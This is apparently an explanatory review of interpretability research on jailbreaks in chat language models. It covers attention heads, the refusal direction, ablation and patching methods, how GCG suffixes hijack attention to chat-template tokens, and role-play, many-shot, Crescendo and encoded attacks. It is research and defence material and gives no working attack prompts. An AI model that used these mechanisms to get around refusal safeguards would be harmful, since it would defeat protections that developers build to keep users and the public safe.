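# Attention Heads Associated with Jailbreaks: How They Are Catalogued, Visualised and Misread

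## Attention heads, attention patterns and jailbreaks

Chat assistants run on language models, which are programs that predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Almost all current language models are transformers, in which small units called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A model contains hundreds or thousands of heads, and researchers have tried to find which ones behave differently when a jailbreak works.

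Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, disabled heads one at a time and found that refusal depends on a small minority of them. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, compared heads' outputs for a plainly harmful request with their outputs when the same request appears inside a successful attack. They found that the attack suppresses some heads while others stay active. Both groups would call their heads important for safety, but they applied different tests. The phrase "jailbreak-associated head" therefore means little unless the writer states which test linked the head to whether a jailbreak succeeds.

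Authors often describe such heads with a chart of the tokens each one attends to. The chart is easy to draw but shows only part of what a head computes.

### What a head computes

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds in a small model and tens of thousands in the largest. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the vector at every position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added.

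Each layer has a set of attention heads, which work in parallel, and an MLP, a block of artificial neurons that processes each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions. If the first word of an answer depends on a word near the start of the prompt, a head or chain of heads must have carried the information there.

At each position, a head uses matrices learned in training to compute three shorter vectors from the residual stream, called the query, the key and the value. The query comes from the position that receives information, and the keys and values come from the positions that may supply it. The head multiplies the query by each key, number by number, and adds up the products to get one score for each of those positions. Models also divide the scores by a constant to keep them moderate. A mask rules out later positions, so a token can receive information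 only from itself and earlier tokens.

Softmax then turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The head uses these weights to average the values, and a last matrix converts the average into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream.

If each word in the text "Rain fell all night" is one token, a head at "night" might compute the scores 2, 1, 0 and 0 for the four words in order. Softmax exponentiates these scores to get 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, then divides each by their total, 12.11, to get weights of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08 (which add up to 0.99 because of rounding). A word that scores one point higher than another always gets about 2.7 times its weight. These four weights form the bottom row of the head's attention pattern, the full table of its weights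 for one text. The scores for "night" and those behind the middle rows are invented.

| Attending token | Rain | fell | all | night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1.00 | | | |
| fell | 0.73 | 0.27 | | |
| all | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 | |
| night | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The mask causes the blank cells. The top row reads 1.00 in every head and for every text because the first token can attend only to itself. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) treats each cell as a weighted edge between two positions, which is useful for asking what happens if an edge is cut.

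The whole computation fits on one line:

output at position i = Σ_j A_ij · W_OV x_j

Here x_j is the residual stream at position j as the head receives it, A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j, and the sum runs over all positions j up to and including i. W_OV is the product of the matrix that computes the values and the matrix that maps their weighted average back to the residual stream. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors before each step, as most papers on the subject do.

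Elhage and colleagues use this formula to distinguish two separate parts of a head, and most later work relies on this distinction. The QK circuit, made from the query and key matrices, determines where the head attends, and so fixes A_ij. The OV circuit, W_OV, determines what the head copies from there. If one ran a model, saved every attention pattern, and ran it again with those patterns held fixed, each head's output would be a linear function of the vectors at the positions it attends to.

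A word with a small attention weight can contribute more to a head's output than a word with a large one. Suppose that, for one number in the head's output at "night", the OV circuit turns "Rain" into 0.1, "fell" into 1, and the other two words into 0. "Rain" then contributes 0.61 × 0.1, or about 0.06, and "fell" contributes 0.22. "fell" has little more than a third of the weight of "Rain" but contributes more than three times as much. Attention sinks are extreme cases found in real models. These positions, often the first token, receive large weights but contribute little content.

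Attention patterns are harder to interpret in deeper models. Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers and no MLPs, where they could trace most of what a head handles back to individual words. In the twentieth layer of a large model, x_j is the vector that the previous nineteen layers have built up at position j, and "the head attends to *fell*" is shorthand for attending to that vector. Earlier heads also write into the residual stream from which later heads compute their queries and keys, so a change in an early head may change a late head's attention pattern.

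### How authors number heads

Llama-2-7B-Chat, the openly available Meta model that Zhou and colleagues used for much of their work, has 32 layers of 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. Zhou and colleagues refer to the same head as both "2-26" and "Head-26 of Layer-2". Yin and colleagues use the pair (l, h), for layer and head, and *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) uses labels such as L2H6.

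Papers differ in whether they number layers and heads from 0 or 1, which matters more than how they punctuate the labels. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) counts both from 0, to match the code, while the survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024) counts both from 1. L2H6 is therefore the seventh head of the third layer if counting starts at 0, and the sixth head of the second layer if it starts at 1. Some authors mix the two conventions. Yin and colleagues, for example, number layers from 0, but their pseudocode numbers heads from 1. The pseudocode of Zhou and colleagues starts both counts at 1, but program code usually starts at 0, so it is safest to check their released code before looking up head 2-26.

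A label also identifies a head only within its own model. Head 2-26 of Llama-2-7B-Chat has no special relation to head 2-26 of a model trained separately from scratch. Models fine-tuned from the same base are a partial exception. Zhou and colleagues found considerable overlap between the safety heads of two such models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B.

### Refusal, jailbreaks and attack success rate

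A refusal is a response in which the model declines a request, typically with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". These phrases make refusals easy to count. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) counted a response as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list. They also used a second model, which Meta had trained to recognise harmful content, to classify whether each response was safe, because a response without a stock phrase may still be gibberish.

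The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers, as judged by a stated grader. Arditi and colleagues compared attacks using the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues used a list of keywords that contains obvious refusals but also "However" and "In fact", so a fully compliant answer with "However" anywhere in it counts as a refusal. A keyword grader can also make the opposite error and count an evasive answer as a success because it contains nothing on the list. To catch some of these, Zhou and colleagues filtered out very short and repetitive responses. Attack success rates from different graders are not on the same scale, so a small gap between them is best ignored.

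The name of the measure can also mislead, because the measure need not involve a jailbreak prompt. Zhou and colleagues gave the model plain harmful requests, altered a head, and reported how many requests the model then answered. Their results show that refusal of plain requests depends on the head. Testing whether any actual jailbreak works through the same head requires an experiment with jailbreak prompts, in which an attacker has added tokens around the request.

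### The refusal direction

Much of the work on heads needs a way to measure refusal inside the model, before it has produced a word. The usual instrument is the refusal direction, a direction in the residual stream along which refusal can grow stronger or weaker. Arditi and colleagues computed it from two sets of 128 instructions, one harmful and one harmless. They recorded the residual stream at the chat-template tokens, the fixed formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's answer. They averaged the recordings within each set and subtracted:

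refusal direction = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

The subtraction removes what the two sets share, such as being English instructions that have just ended, and leaves what differs between them. Each combination of layer and template position gives a candidate direction. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate validation prompts. Removing it made the model stop refusing, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, with little other change in behaviour. They found such a direction in all 13 open chat models they tried.

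Later papers use the same name for slightly different vectors. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) takes its candidates from the final instruction token. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts it did not, and for one version averages over the model's entire written reasoning. Harmful and harmless instructions differ in subject matter as well as in whether the model refuses them, so a vector computed from their difference may reflect both dangerous subject matter and refusal. This matters for jailbreaks, where the topic is still dangerous but the model no longer refuses.

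Not everyone accepts that a single direction is enough to capture refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of its evaluation sets. It presents its interventions as tests of whether these directions are relevant and does not claim that they mediate refusal. Yin and colleagues rely on one direction but call it a first-order summary. That seems the right way to treat it, as a good measure of refusal that may miss part of it.

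### Three interventions

Ablation neutralises a component, such as one attention head, by replacing its output, and measures how the model's output changes. The result depends on the replacement, which can be zeros, the component's average output over many texts, or its output on another text. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) favours the last option because the network actually produces such values.

Activation patching replaces a component's output in one run with its output from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of saving activations from "The Louvre is in" and inserting them while the model reads "The Colosseum is in". A shift in the prediction from Rome towards Paris shows that the patched component carries information about the landmark.

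Attention knockout stops chosen positions from attending to chosen earlier ones by setting the attention scores between them to minus infinity, so that softmax gives them a weight of zero. Geva and colleagues, who proposed the method, block this attention in every head across a window of several layers, and *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) does the same. Their results therefore concern a route between positions, not a particular head.

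### Where, what and whether it matters

An attention pattern shows completely where a head attends in one text, but it doesn't show what the head writes. That depends on the OV circuit and on the contents of the residual stream at the positions the head attends to, and no attention pattern contains either. In the "Rain fell all night" example, a reader of the table would have picked the wrong word as the main source of the output.

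Observation alone cannot show whether the model's answer depends on a head. A head may write strongly along the refusal direction while later layers cancel its contribution, or while a dozen other heads write the same thing. Yin and colleagues sorted heads by how their outputs changed under attack, described the result only as a statistical association, and then ran interventions.

Interventions also need care, because they can test for two kinds of dependence. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching a component from a working run into a failing one tests whether it is sufficient to restore a behaviour. Patching in the opposite direction tests whether the component is necessary, and a head can be sufficient without being necessary, or the reverse. Some models also have backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then partly compensate for it, so ablating that other head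 makes it look less important than it is.

The results also depend on which part of the head the experimenter disturbs. Zhou and colleagues disabled heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat in two ways. The first made a head spread its attention equally over all available positions (0.25 for each word in the bottom row of the table). The second shrank the head's output almost to nothing without changing its attention pattern. They ranked the heads by how much each method changed the model's internal response to harmful requests, and the two top-ten lists shared almost no heads.

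## Which tokens a jailbreak depends on

It helps to identify the tokens a jailbreak depends on before looking for the heads it works through. A token is jailbreak-critical if blocking the information that flows from it turns a successful attack into a refusal. The same test applies to a group of tokens, such as an entire suffix.

The outcome has to be a refusal, not just the absence of a harmful answer. Hiding the request from the model would also prevent a harmful answer, but only because the model would no longer have a request to answer.

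A token can attract a lot of attention, as attention sinks do, or sound harmful without being critical. In "How do I make a bomb?", the word "bomb" prompts the model to refuse, so blocking it is unlikely to restore a refusal. Tokens in the attack itself aren't necessarily critical either, since a twenty-token suffix may contain several that the attack doesn't need.

An attention link runs from a source token, which a head copies information from, to a destination token, which it copies information to. In a jailbreak prompt, the sources of interest are the request tokens and the attack tokens. The destinations of most interest are the chat-template tokens, which the attacker doesn't write but whose vectors receive the information that heads copy there. A claim that a suffix is critical should also name the destination, because cutting the suffix's link to one destination may stop the attack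 while cutting its link to another has no effect.

### Why the chat template matters

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a suffix comes after the request, so the causal mask stops it from changing anything the model computes at the request tokens. The suffix can affect only what the model computes at the suffix's own tokens, the chat template tokens that follow and the answer.

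A jailbreak could plausibly act on the template tokens. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, argue that models rely too heavily on information gathered there when they decide whether a request is safe. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, gave three models plain harmful requests with and without the template tokens that follow the user's message. Removing these tokens lowered the refusal rate from 100% to 85% in Llama2-Chat-7B, from 98% to 81% in Qwen2-Instruct-7B, and from 96% to 59% in Llama3-Instruct-8B. All three models still refused most requests without the tokens, so refusal depends only partly on them.

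Zhao and colleagues also compared the model's vectors at two positions. Vectors at the last token of the user's message grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last template token grouped mainly by whether the model went on to refuse. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

Hu and colleagues found a strong refusal signal even earlier in the prompt. They copied activations from a harmful question into a harmless one that differed by one key term, and checked whether the model then refused the harmless question. Over 40 pairs of prompts, the effect peaked in the middle layers at the tokens just after the harmful term. In the pair they examined most closely, it faded over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last one. The experiment shows where a refusal can start. A suffix that comes later leaves those positions intact,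 so it must somehow keep their contents from determining the answer.

### Cutting the link from suffix to template

The most direct test of how a suffix does this is in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, by Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025). They studied GCG, an automated attack that searches for a suffix, usually gibberish, that makes the model likely to start its answer by agreeing. They paired 1,200 suffixes with 741 harmful requests, giving nearly 900,000 prompts for Gemma2-2B, a small Google model. A classifier graded each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted 0.65 or more as a success and 0.35 or less as a failure. The suffixes are less independent than their number suggests, because they come from only 300 runs of the search and include intermediate results.

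The study used attention knockout on about 1,000 successful attacks, cutting the links from the suffix to one later group of tokens at a time, in every head and every layer. Cutting the link to the chat template made nearly all the attacks fail, even though the answer tokens could still attend to the suffix directly. Cutting the link to the answer's opening words only occasionally made an attack fail. The jailbreaks therefore depend on the link from the suffix to the template.

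The suffix does more than make the model start its answer with an agreeable word such as "Sure". Ben-Tov and colleagues forced the answer to start with "Sure", or with meaningless filler, and cut the link again. Nearly all the attacks still failed. When they supplied a longer opening that already agreed to the specific request, cutting the link stopped fewer attacks, though still more than 60% for most suffixes. A long enough opening can therefore do part of what the suffix does.

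They then ran the experiment in the other direction. For 300 pairs of prompts with the same request, one a successful attack and one a failure, they recorded the heads' outputs at the template tokens in the successful run and patched them into the failed run. This made most of the failed attacks succeed. Extending the patch to the first few tokens of the answer raised the success rate slightly further.

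In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, the knockout shows that the link is necessary, and the patching suggests that it is mostly sufficient. The patching evidence is less specific because the heads' output at the template tokens contains information from the whole prompt, including the request, so the patch may carry over more than the suffix's contribution. Both experiments also treat the heads as a group and cover only Gemma2-2B.

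### The dominance score

To measure how much the suffix contributes along this route, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. It applies to the last template token, the position from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. For one layer, the contribution of an earlier token j to this position i is

c_j = Σ_h A_ij^h · W_OV^h x_j

This is the formula for a head's output from the previous section, restricted to one source token and summed over all the heads h in the layer. Adding up c_j for all tokens gives c, the layer's total attention output at that position. The dominance of a group of tokens T, such as the suffix, is

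D(T) = (Σ_{j in T} c_j) · c / (c · c)

The dot is a dot product, the operation a head uses to score a key against a query. The dominance score is the share of the total that comes from the group, counting only the part of the group's contribution that points in the same direction as the total.

Suppose the vectors had just two numbers, and the suffix contributed (4, 1), the request (−1, 1) and everything else (1, 0). The total would be (4, 2), and c · c would be 16 + 4 = 20. The suffix would score (16 + 2) / 20 = 0.9, the request (−4 + 2) / 20 = −0.1, and the rest 4 / 20 = 0.2. The scores always sum to 1, but a group's score is negative if its vector points away from the total. Because the formula includes the OV circuit, a token with a large attention weight still scores low if the circuit outputs little for it.

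For a request about making a bomb, Ben-Tov and colleagues compared a GCG suffix with a row of exclamation marks. The GCG suffix dominated the last template token from about layer 15, while the request's share began to fall after about layer 7. (*Attention Slipping* (2025) concerns a similar decline in attention to the request.) They then averaged the score over the upper half of the layers for 30 harmful requests and six kinds of suffix, including random words, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak that orders the model to comply. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as any other kind. The handwritten jailbreak's lower score is an early sign that other attacks may work differently.

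GCG suffixes also vary in how widely they work. Most succeed on more than 2% of the harmful requests, and the strongest on 20% to 60%. In a sample of 350 suffixes, those with higher dominance at layer 20 tended to succeed on more requests. The rank correlation was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62), where 1 would mean that both measures put the suffixes in the same order.

Ben-Tov and colleagues picked layer 20 because the correlation was among the highest there, which could have inflated the figure. However, they chose it using 10 requests and got similar values on 20 others. The trend also held among attempts that the model refused, so it isn't just a by-product of success. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model from Alibaba, the correlation at layer 21 was 0.62 for 100 suffixes. The researchers call strong dominance an essential property of the suffixes that work most widely, but a correlation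 of 0.55 supports a weaker claim because it leaves much of the variation unexplained. The score also measures only how much the suffix contributes, not whether that contribution opposes the refusal direction, and it leaves out the MLPs.

### Suppressing the suffix's influence

If an attack depends on a few strong contributions to the template tokens, weakening them should stop it. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this with a defence they call hijacking suppression. It takes the 1% of contributions from user-message tokens to template tokens that have the largest attention weights, and scales them down to a tenth of their size. It needs no training. It also doesn't require identifying which tokens belong to an attack, so it can run on ordinary prompts too.

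They tried it on 1,500 GCG prompts for each of three models. They also measured each model's usefulness by how often a judge preferred its answers to an older model's on harmless requests (AlpacaEval) and by its accuracy on a large multiple-choice exam (MMLU).

| Model | Attack success rate | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
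| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

The starting rates are all 60% because each test set was built from 60% successful attacks, 20% failures and 20% borderline cases, so they do not measure how often GCG works in general. The drops are still large, and they extend the evidence beyond Gemma2. The defence did little harm on either measure, although it noticeably changed the wording of harmless answers. Their overlap with the original answers averaged between 0.55 and 0.70, where 1 means identical. All the suffixes came from attacks on the undefended models, so an attacker who searched for suffixes with the defence switched on might do better.

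### Jailbreaks without a suffix

GCG is convenient to study because the attack tokens form one block after the request. In a role-play jailbreak, the request may be part of the story, so blocking the attack would also block the request. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) avoid this problem by replacing information instead of blocking it. They take a successful jailbreak and the plain version of the same request, which the model refuses, and align the two prompts by repeating or skipping tokens of the plain version. They then patch the jailbreak run with values from the plain run, one position and one feature at a time, until the model's first token matches the refusal. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's vectors into parts that are easier to interpret.

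In Llama-3.1-8B, six to eight such changes in an early layer restored refusal on average. The changes fell mostly within the user's message in early layers and shifted towards the chat template in middle layers. Kumar and Ahuja treat the user's message as one block, so their results don't separate request tokens from attack tokens. They also report a shift towards punctuation, but this overlaps with the shift towards the template because they count every template token as punctuation.

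Their main example is a jailbreak that tells the model to act in a "Developer Mode". Two changes in layer 11 were enough to restore refusal. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, at the template token that introduces the assistant's answer. The other weakened a feature that responds to harmless questions about code, at a punctuation mark in the user's message. Neither position contains a word that a reader would pick out as the attack. The punctuation mark probably stores information that heads copied from earlier words, which would make it a destination as well as a source. This test shows that restoring information at these positions is enough to bring back refusal, but not that the attack needs them.

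Many-shot jailbreaks fill the prompt with example dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) describes the effect as the model continuing a pattern, and notes that it doesn't depend on any particular formatting. Attack success rises with the number of examples. Blocking one of a hundred examples would probably change little, so no single example would be critical by the definition, even though the whole set clearly is. A better test would block more and more examples and record when refusal returns. According to *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026), existing studies show that the attack works but don't explain why many examples make the model comply.

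Multi-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation. One such attack, Crescendo, starts with harmless questions and moves towards a harmful answer by building on the model's own replies. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examines five successful cases of Crescendo. The researchers kept the final harmful answer fixed, changed the conversation before it, and used a classifier to estimate how much of the answer the model represented as harmful. Blocking attention to the model's earlier replies raised this share clearly in some cases and barely in others. Presenting the whole conversation as a single user message, without the markers for the assistant's turns, barely changed it. Replacing the conversation with a direct request consistently raised it. These results suggest that the attack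 depends at least partly on the user's harmless-looking questions. But because the answer was fixed, the model could not refuse, so the tests don't show that any of the tokens are critical.

Encoded requests, which the user writes in a cipher or another disguise, are even harder to test by blocking tokens. The same tokens state the request and hide it, so blocking them leaves the model with nothing to refuse. Encoded requests also contain no plainly harmful word after which a refusal could start to form, and Hu and colleagues treat them as a boundary case for a jailbreak detector based on their findings. Replacing the encoded request with its plain version would be a more informative test, as long as the model can decode the original.

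Jailbreaks that all produce a harmful answer can still differ in the vectors they produce at the same token position. Zhao and colleagues used the model's vectors at the end of the user's message to classify successful jailbreaks as harmful or harmless. For GCG suffixes, the classifier recognised between 91% and 100% as harmful, depending on the model. For requests reworded to be persuasive, it recognised only 42% to 75%, so in many of these cases the model seems not to have represented the request as harmful. For requests inserted into ready-made jailbreak prompts, it recognised all of them in two models but only 54% in Qwen2. Any claim that something is "jailbreak-critical" therefore has to specify the attack family, and a result from one model needs checking before it is applied to another.

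## Heads identified by removing or altering them

The suffix experiments in the previous section cut links in every head at once, so they don't show which heads an attack works through. The most direct way to find out is to change only one head and check whether the model still refuses. A head counts if changing it affects refusal, but this definition leaves open how to change the head, which prompts to use and how to recognise a refusal. Studies that made different choices have reached opposite conclusions.

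### Scoring one head on one request

Zhou and colleagues estimated that disabling each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat in turn and generating full answers each time would take about 850 hours on one graphics processor. They cut this to six hours with Ships (Safety Head ImPortant Score), which needs only what the model computes before it generates any text.

For a single harmful request q, Ships compares two sets of predictions for the next token, p from the intact model and p_h from the model with head h disabled:

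Ships(q, h) = Σ_t p(t) · log( p(t) / p_h(t) )

The sum runs over all tokens t in the vocabulary. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the two sets of predictions are identical, and it grows as the altered model gives less probability to the tokens that the intact model favoured. Suppose the intact model gives a probability of 0.9 to a token that starts a refusal and 0.1 to one that starts an agreement. A head scores about 0.04 if disabling it changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, and about 0.37 if disabling it changes them to 0.5 and 0.5.

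KL divergence measures how much removing a head changes the model's output, but not whether the change moves the model towards compliance. A head whose removal turns "I cannot" into "I'm sorry" can score as high as one whose removal makes the model comply. Zhou and colleagues argue that this rarely matters, because refusals tend to start in the same way and most heads have little effect, so a departure from the usual refusal probably leads towards compliance.

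They tested this by disabling the highest-scoring head for each request and then generating an answer. To disable a head, they flattened its attention pattern so that it attended equally to all available positions. The average attack success rate over three collections of harmful requests rose from 0.04 to 0.64 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 0.27 to 0.55 in Vicuna-7B. The top head could differ between requests, so the 0.64 isn't a measurement of any particular head.

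These figures come from prompts in a plain question-and-answer layout, not Llama's own chat template. With the official template and system prompt, the intact model answered none of the requests, and disabling the top head raised the share it answered to a little over 0.3. This lower figure better reflects the model's behaviour in normal use, because refusal depends partly on the chat-template tokens.

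### Scoring heads on a whole dataset

To find heads that matter for many requests, Zhou and colleagues recorded the residual stream in the top layer for every request in a dataset and stacked the vectors into a matrix, one row per request. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to extract the main patterns in a matrix, gave them a small set of directions. They repeated this with a head disabled and added up the principal angles between the old and new sets:

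Ships(Q, h) = φ_1 + φ_2 + … + φ_r

Here Q is the dataset, r is the number of directions kept, and each φ is a principal angle. Principal angles measure how far one flat surface tilts from another. Two pages of a half-open book share the spine, so their first principal angle is zero, and the second is the angle between the pages.

Because each request is one row, the patterns extracted for this score describe how the requests relate to one another. The score therefore doesn't measure refusal directly either. A change that rotated every request's vector in the same way would score zero, even if it made the model comply with every request.

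Heads may also work together, so Zhou and colleagues built a search called Sahara (Safety Attention Head AttRibution Algorithm). It starts with an empty group, tries adding each head in turn, keeps the one that gives the highest score, and repeats, usually stopping at five heads or fewer. In a model with 1,024 heads, five rounds take about 5,000 trials, whereas testing every possible group of five would take roughly nine trillion. This greedy search can miss two heads that compensate for each other, because disabling either one alone changes little.

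Zhou and colleagues disabled each head in turn and found that the same few mattered on two datasets, with head 2-26 having the largest effect. Disabling larger groups of heads increased the effect only up to a point. Beyond that, the model produced nonsense, which the grader counted as failure.

The overlap between the safety heads of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B suggests that these heads come from their shared base model. Zhou and colleagues also replaced the chat model's attention parameters with the base model's, and the result was nearly as safe as the original chat model. Safety training therefore seems to have relied on existing attention heads and made its important changes elsewhere.

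Disabling the safety heads reduced performance only slightly on five other tasks, including answering science questions and working out what a pronoun refers to. The losses from flattening were typically smaller than those from two standard pruning methods. However, these tasks only require choosing between short answers, so they are a weak test of whether the model's longer answers remain normal.

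Only one of the experiments combined the ablation with a jailbreak, which forced the model to start its answer with an agreeing phrase. The jailbreak alone succeeded on 35% to 47% of requests, depending on the dataset, and flattening the safety head as well raised this to between 68% and 76%. If the jailbreak had worked by disabling that head, flattening it should have added little. The head seems instead to have supported refusal in many of the cases where the jailbreak alone failed.

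### Why flattening and scaling disagree

Zhou and colleagues' second method of disabling a head scales its output down to almost nothing, and it gave very different results from the first. The table shows the average rise in attack success rate after disabling one to five heads or, in the rows marked "each request", heads chosen separately for every request.

| Model | Heads chosen for | Requests | Flattening | Scaling down |
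|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | whole dataset | Malicious Instruct | +0.68 | +0.02 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | whole dataset | JailbreakBench | +0.63 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | each request | Malicious Instruct | +0.46 | +0.22 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | each request | JailbreakBench | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| Vicuna-7B | whole dataset | Malicious Instruct | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Vicuna-7B | whole dataset | JailbreakBench | +0.33 | +0.08 |

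The most surprising result is in the top row, where scaling did almost nothing. Scaling removes a head's output, which should do at least as much damage as making the head attend to the wrong places.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads extract information about harmful content, which a head can't do if it attends equally to everything. They suggest that scaling has little effect because large models are highly redundant, so other components may compensate.

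Redundancy alone can't explain the gap, because both methods remove the head's original output. If other components can replace that output after scaling, they should be able to replace it after flattening too. The methods differ in what the head writes instead. In the notation used earlier for a head's output at position i:

flattened output = (1/i) · Σ_j W_OV x_j

scaled output ≈ 0

A flattened head still writes to the residual stream, but it now writes an average over the whole prompt, which may be unlike anything the model encountered in training. The rival explanation is that this abnormal output disturbs later layers, and that the head may have contributed little to refusal before it was altered. Head 2-26 is near the start of a 32-layer model, so a disturbance there would pass through almost all the other layers.

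Attention sinks show how large the disturbance could be. Suppose a head gives 0.97 of its attention to a sink that contributes 0, and 0.01 to each of three other tokens that would contribute 3 at full weight. Its normal output is 0.09. Scaling the head down removes that 0.09, which hardly matters. Flattening gives every token a weight of 0.25 and raises the output to 2.25, which is 25 times the normal value. Such a head would look unimportant when scaled down and crucial when flattened, whether or not it had anything to do with safety. These numbers are invented, and head 2-26 may not behave this way.

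The two methods rank the heads so differently that the top row of the table compares different heads as well as different ablations. A fair test would apply both methods to the same head.

Two more experiments would help distinguish between the explanations. One would replace the head's output on a harmful request with its output on a harmless one, which removes the information about harm but keeps the output normal. The other would add the flattened output to the head's usual output, which keeps the information but introduces the disturbance.

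| What the head writes | If it supplies safety information | If flattening disturbs later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Its output on a harmless request | Refusal falls | Refusal holds |
| Its usual output plus the flattened output | Refusal holds | Refusal falls |

The second experiment would be more decisive. In the first, the model might still refuse because other components supply the same information. The second would need a control that adds a random vector of the same size, to check whether any large disturbance has the same effect.

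A control of this kind overturned one result about refusal. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied a jailbreak that forces the model to begin its answer by agreeing. Replacing the residual stream at the start of the answer with an average from harmful prompts restored refusal in every case. An average from harmless prompts did the same, so the effect was not specific to harm. Kwon concluded that the replacement had only disrupted the jailbreak.

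Zhou and colleagues did not run either experiment. They replaced a safety head's output with the average of all heads, but reported only the effect on the model's usefulness. On the present evidence, the rival explanation accounts for the top row more simply. It explains the small losses on other tasks less well, since a badly disturbed model should do worse on those too. Both explanations might be partly right, with the head supplying some information about harm and flattening it causing further damage.

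### Safety heads and continuation heads

Zhou and colleagues mostly used plain harmful requests. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for heads that matter during a jailbreak. They compared two prompts with the same request and the same agreeing phrase. The first put the phrase in the user's message, and the second put it after the user's turn, so the model treated it as the start of its own answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat never complied with the first version but complied with 16% to 58% of requests in the second, depending on the dataset.

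To shortlist heads, Deng and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that aims to isolate the effect of one route through the network. They moved one head's output at a time between the jailbreak run and the refusing run, and measured the change in next-token predictions with KL divergence. They describe inserting outputs from the jailbreak run into the refusing run, but their formula and interpretation fit the reverse. The direction matters because inserting jailbreak outputs tests whether a head can help produce the jailbreak, while the reverse tests whether restoring the head's normal output helps stop it.

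They then set the output of each of the ten highest-ranked heads to zero while the model read the jailbreak prompts. If this raised the attack success rate, they called the head a safety head, and if it lowered the rate, a continuation head. Their examples from Llama-2-7B-Chat are (27, 7), a safety head, and (13, 17), a continuation head. Zeroing three heads of each kind gave these attack success rates:

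| Requests | Nothing zeroed | Safety heads | Continuation heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 34.0% | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 38.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 75.0% | 44.0% | 58.0% |

The random-head column shows that zeroing an arbitrary head has little effect. The other columns are weaker evidence than they look, because Deng and colleagues sorted the heads by this same measure on the same datasets. Zeroing one safety head raised the rate by only 2 to 8 percentage points, far less than the 60 points that Zhou and colleagues found by flattening one head per request in the same model. One possible reason is that flattening does more than remove a head's contribution.

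Deng and colleagues didn't use amplification to sort the heads, so the results of amplifying the safety heads give partly independent support. Amplifying three of them lowered the attack success rate from 16.0% to 4.4% on AdvBench and from 58.0% to 16.0% on MaliciousInstruct. The grading is uncertain because the paper describes its grader both as rule-based matching and as a judgement by GPT-4, and because the model wrote only 32 tokens per answer, too few to show a later refusal.

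Deng and colleagues also asked the models whether requests were harmful, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as answers. Removing the safety heads' contribution in Llama-2-7B-Chat cut the share of harmful requests it recognised from 89% to 51.5%. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share stayed at 97.1%. Only strong amplification had an effect, lowering the share to 44.6%. Deng and colleagues infer that Llama's safety heads recognise harm while Qwen's carry out the refusal, so that amplifying them pushes the model towards "No". The Llama result supports the claim about Llama well, but strong amplification could simply have disrupted Qwen's judgement.

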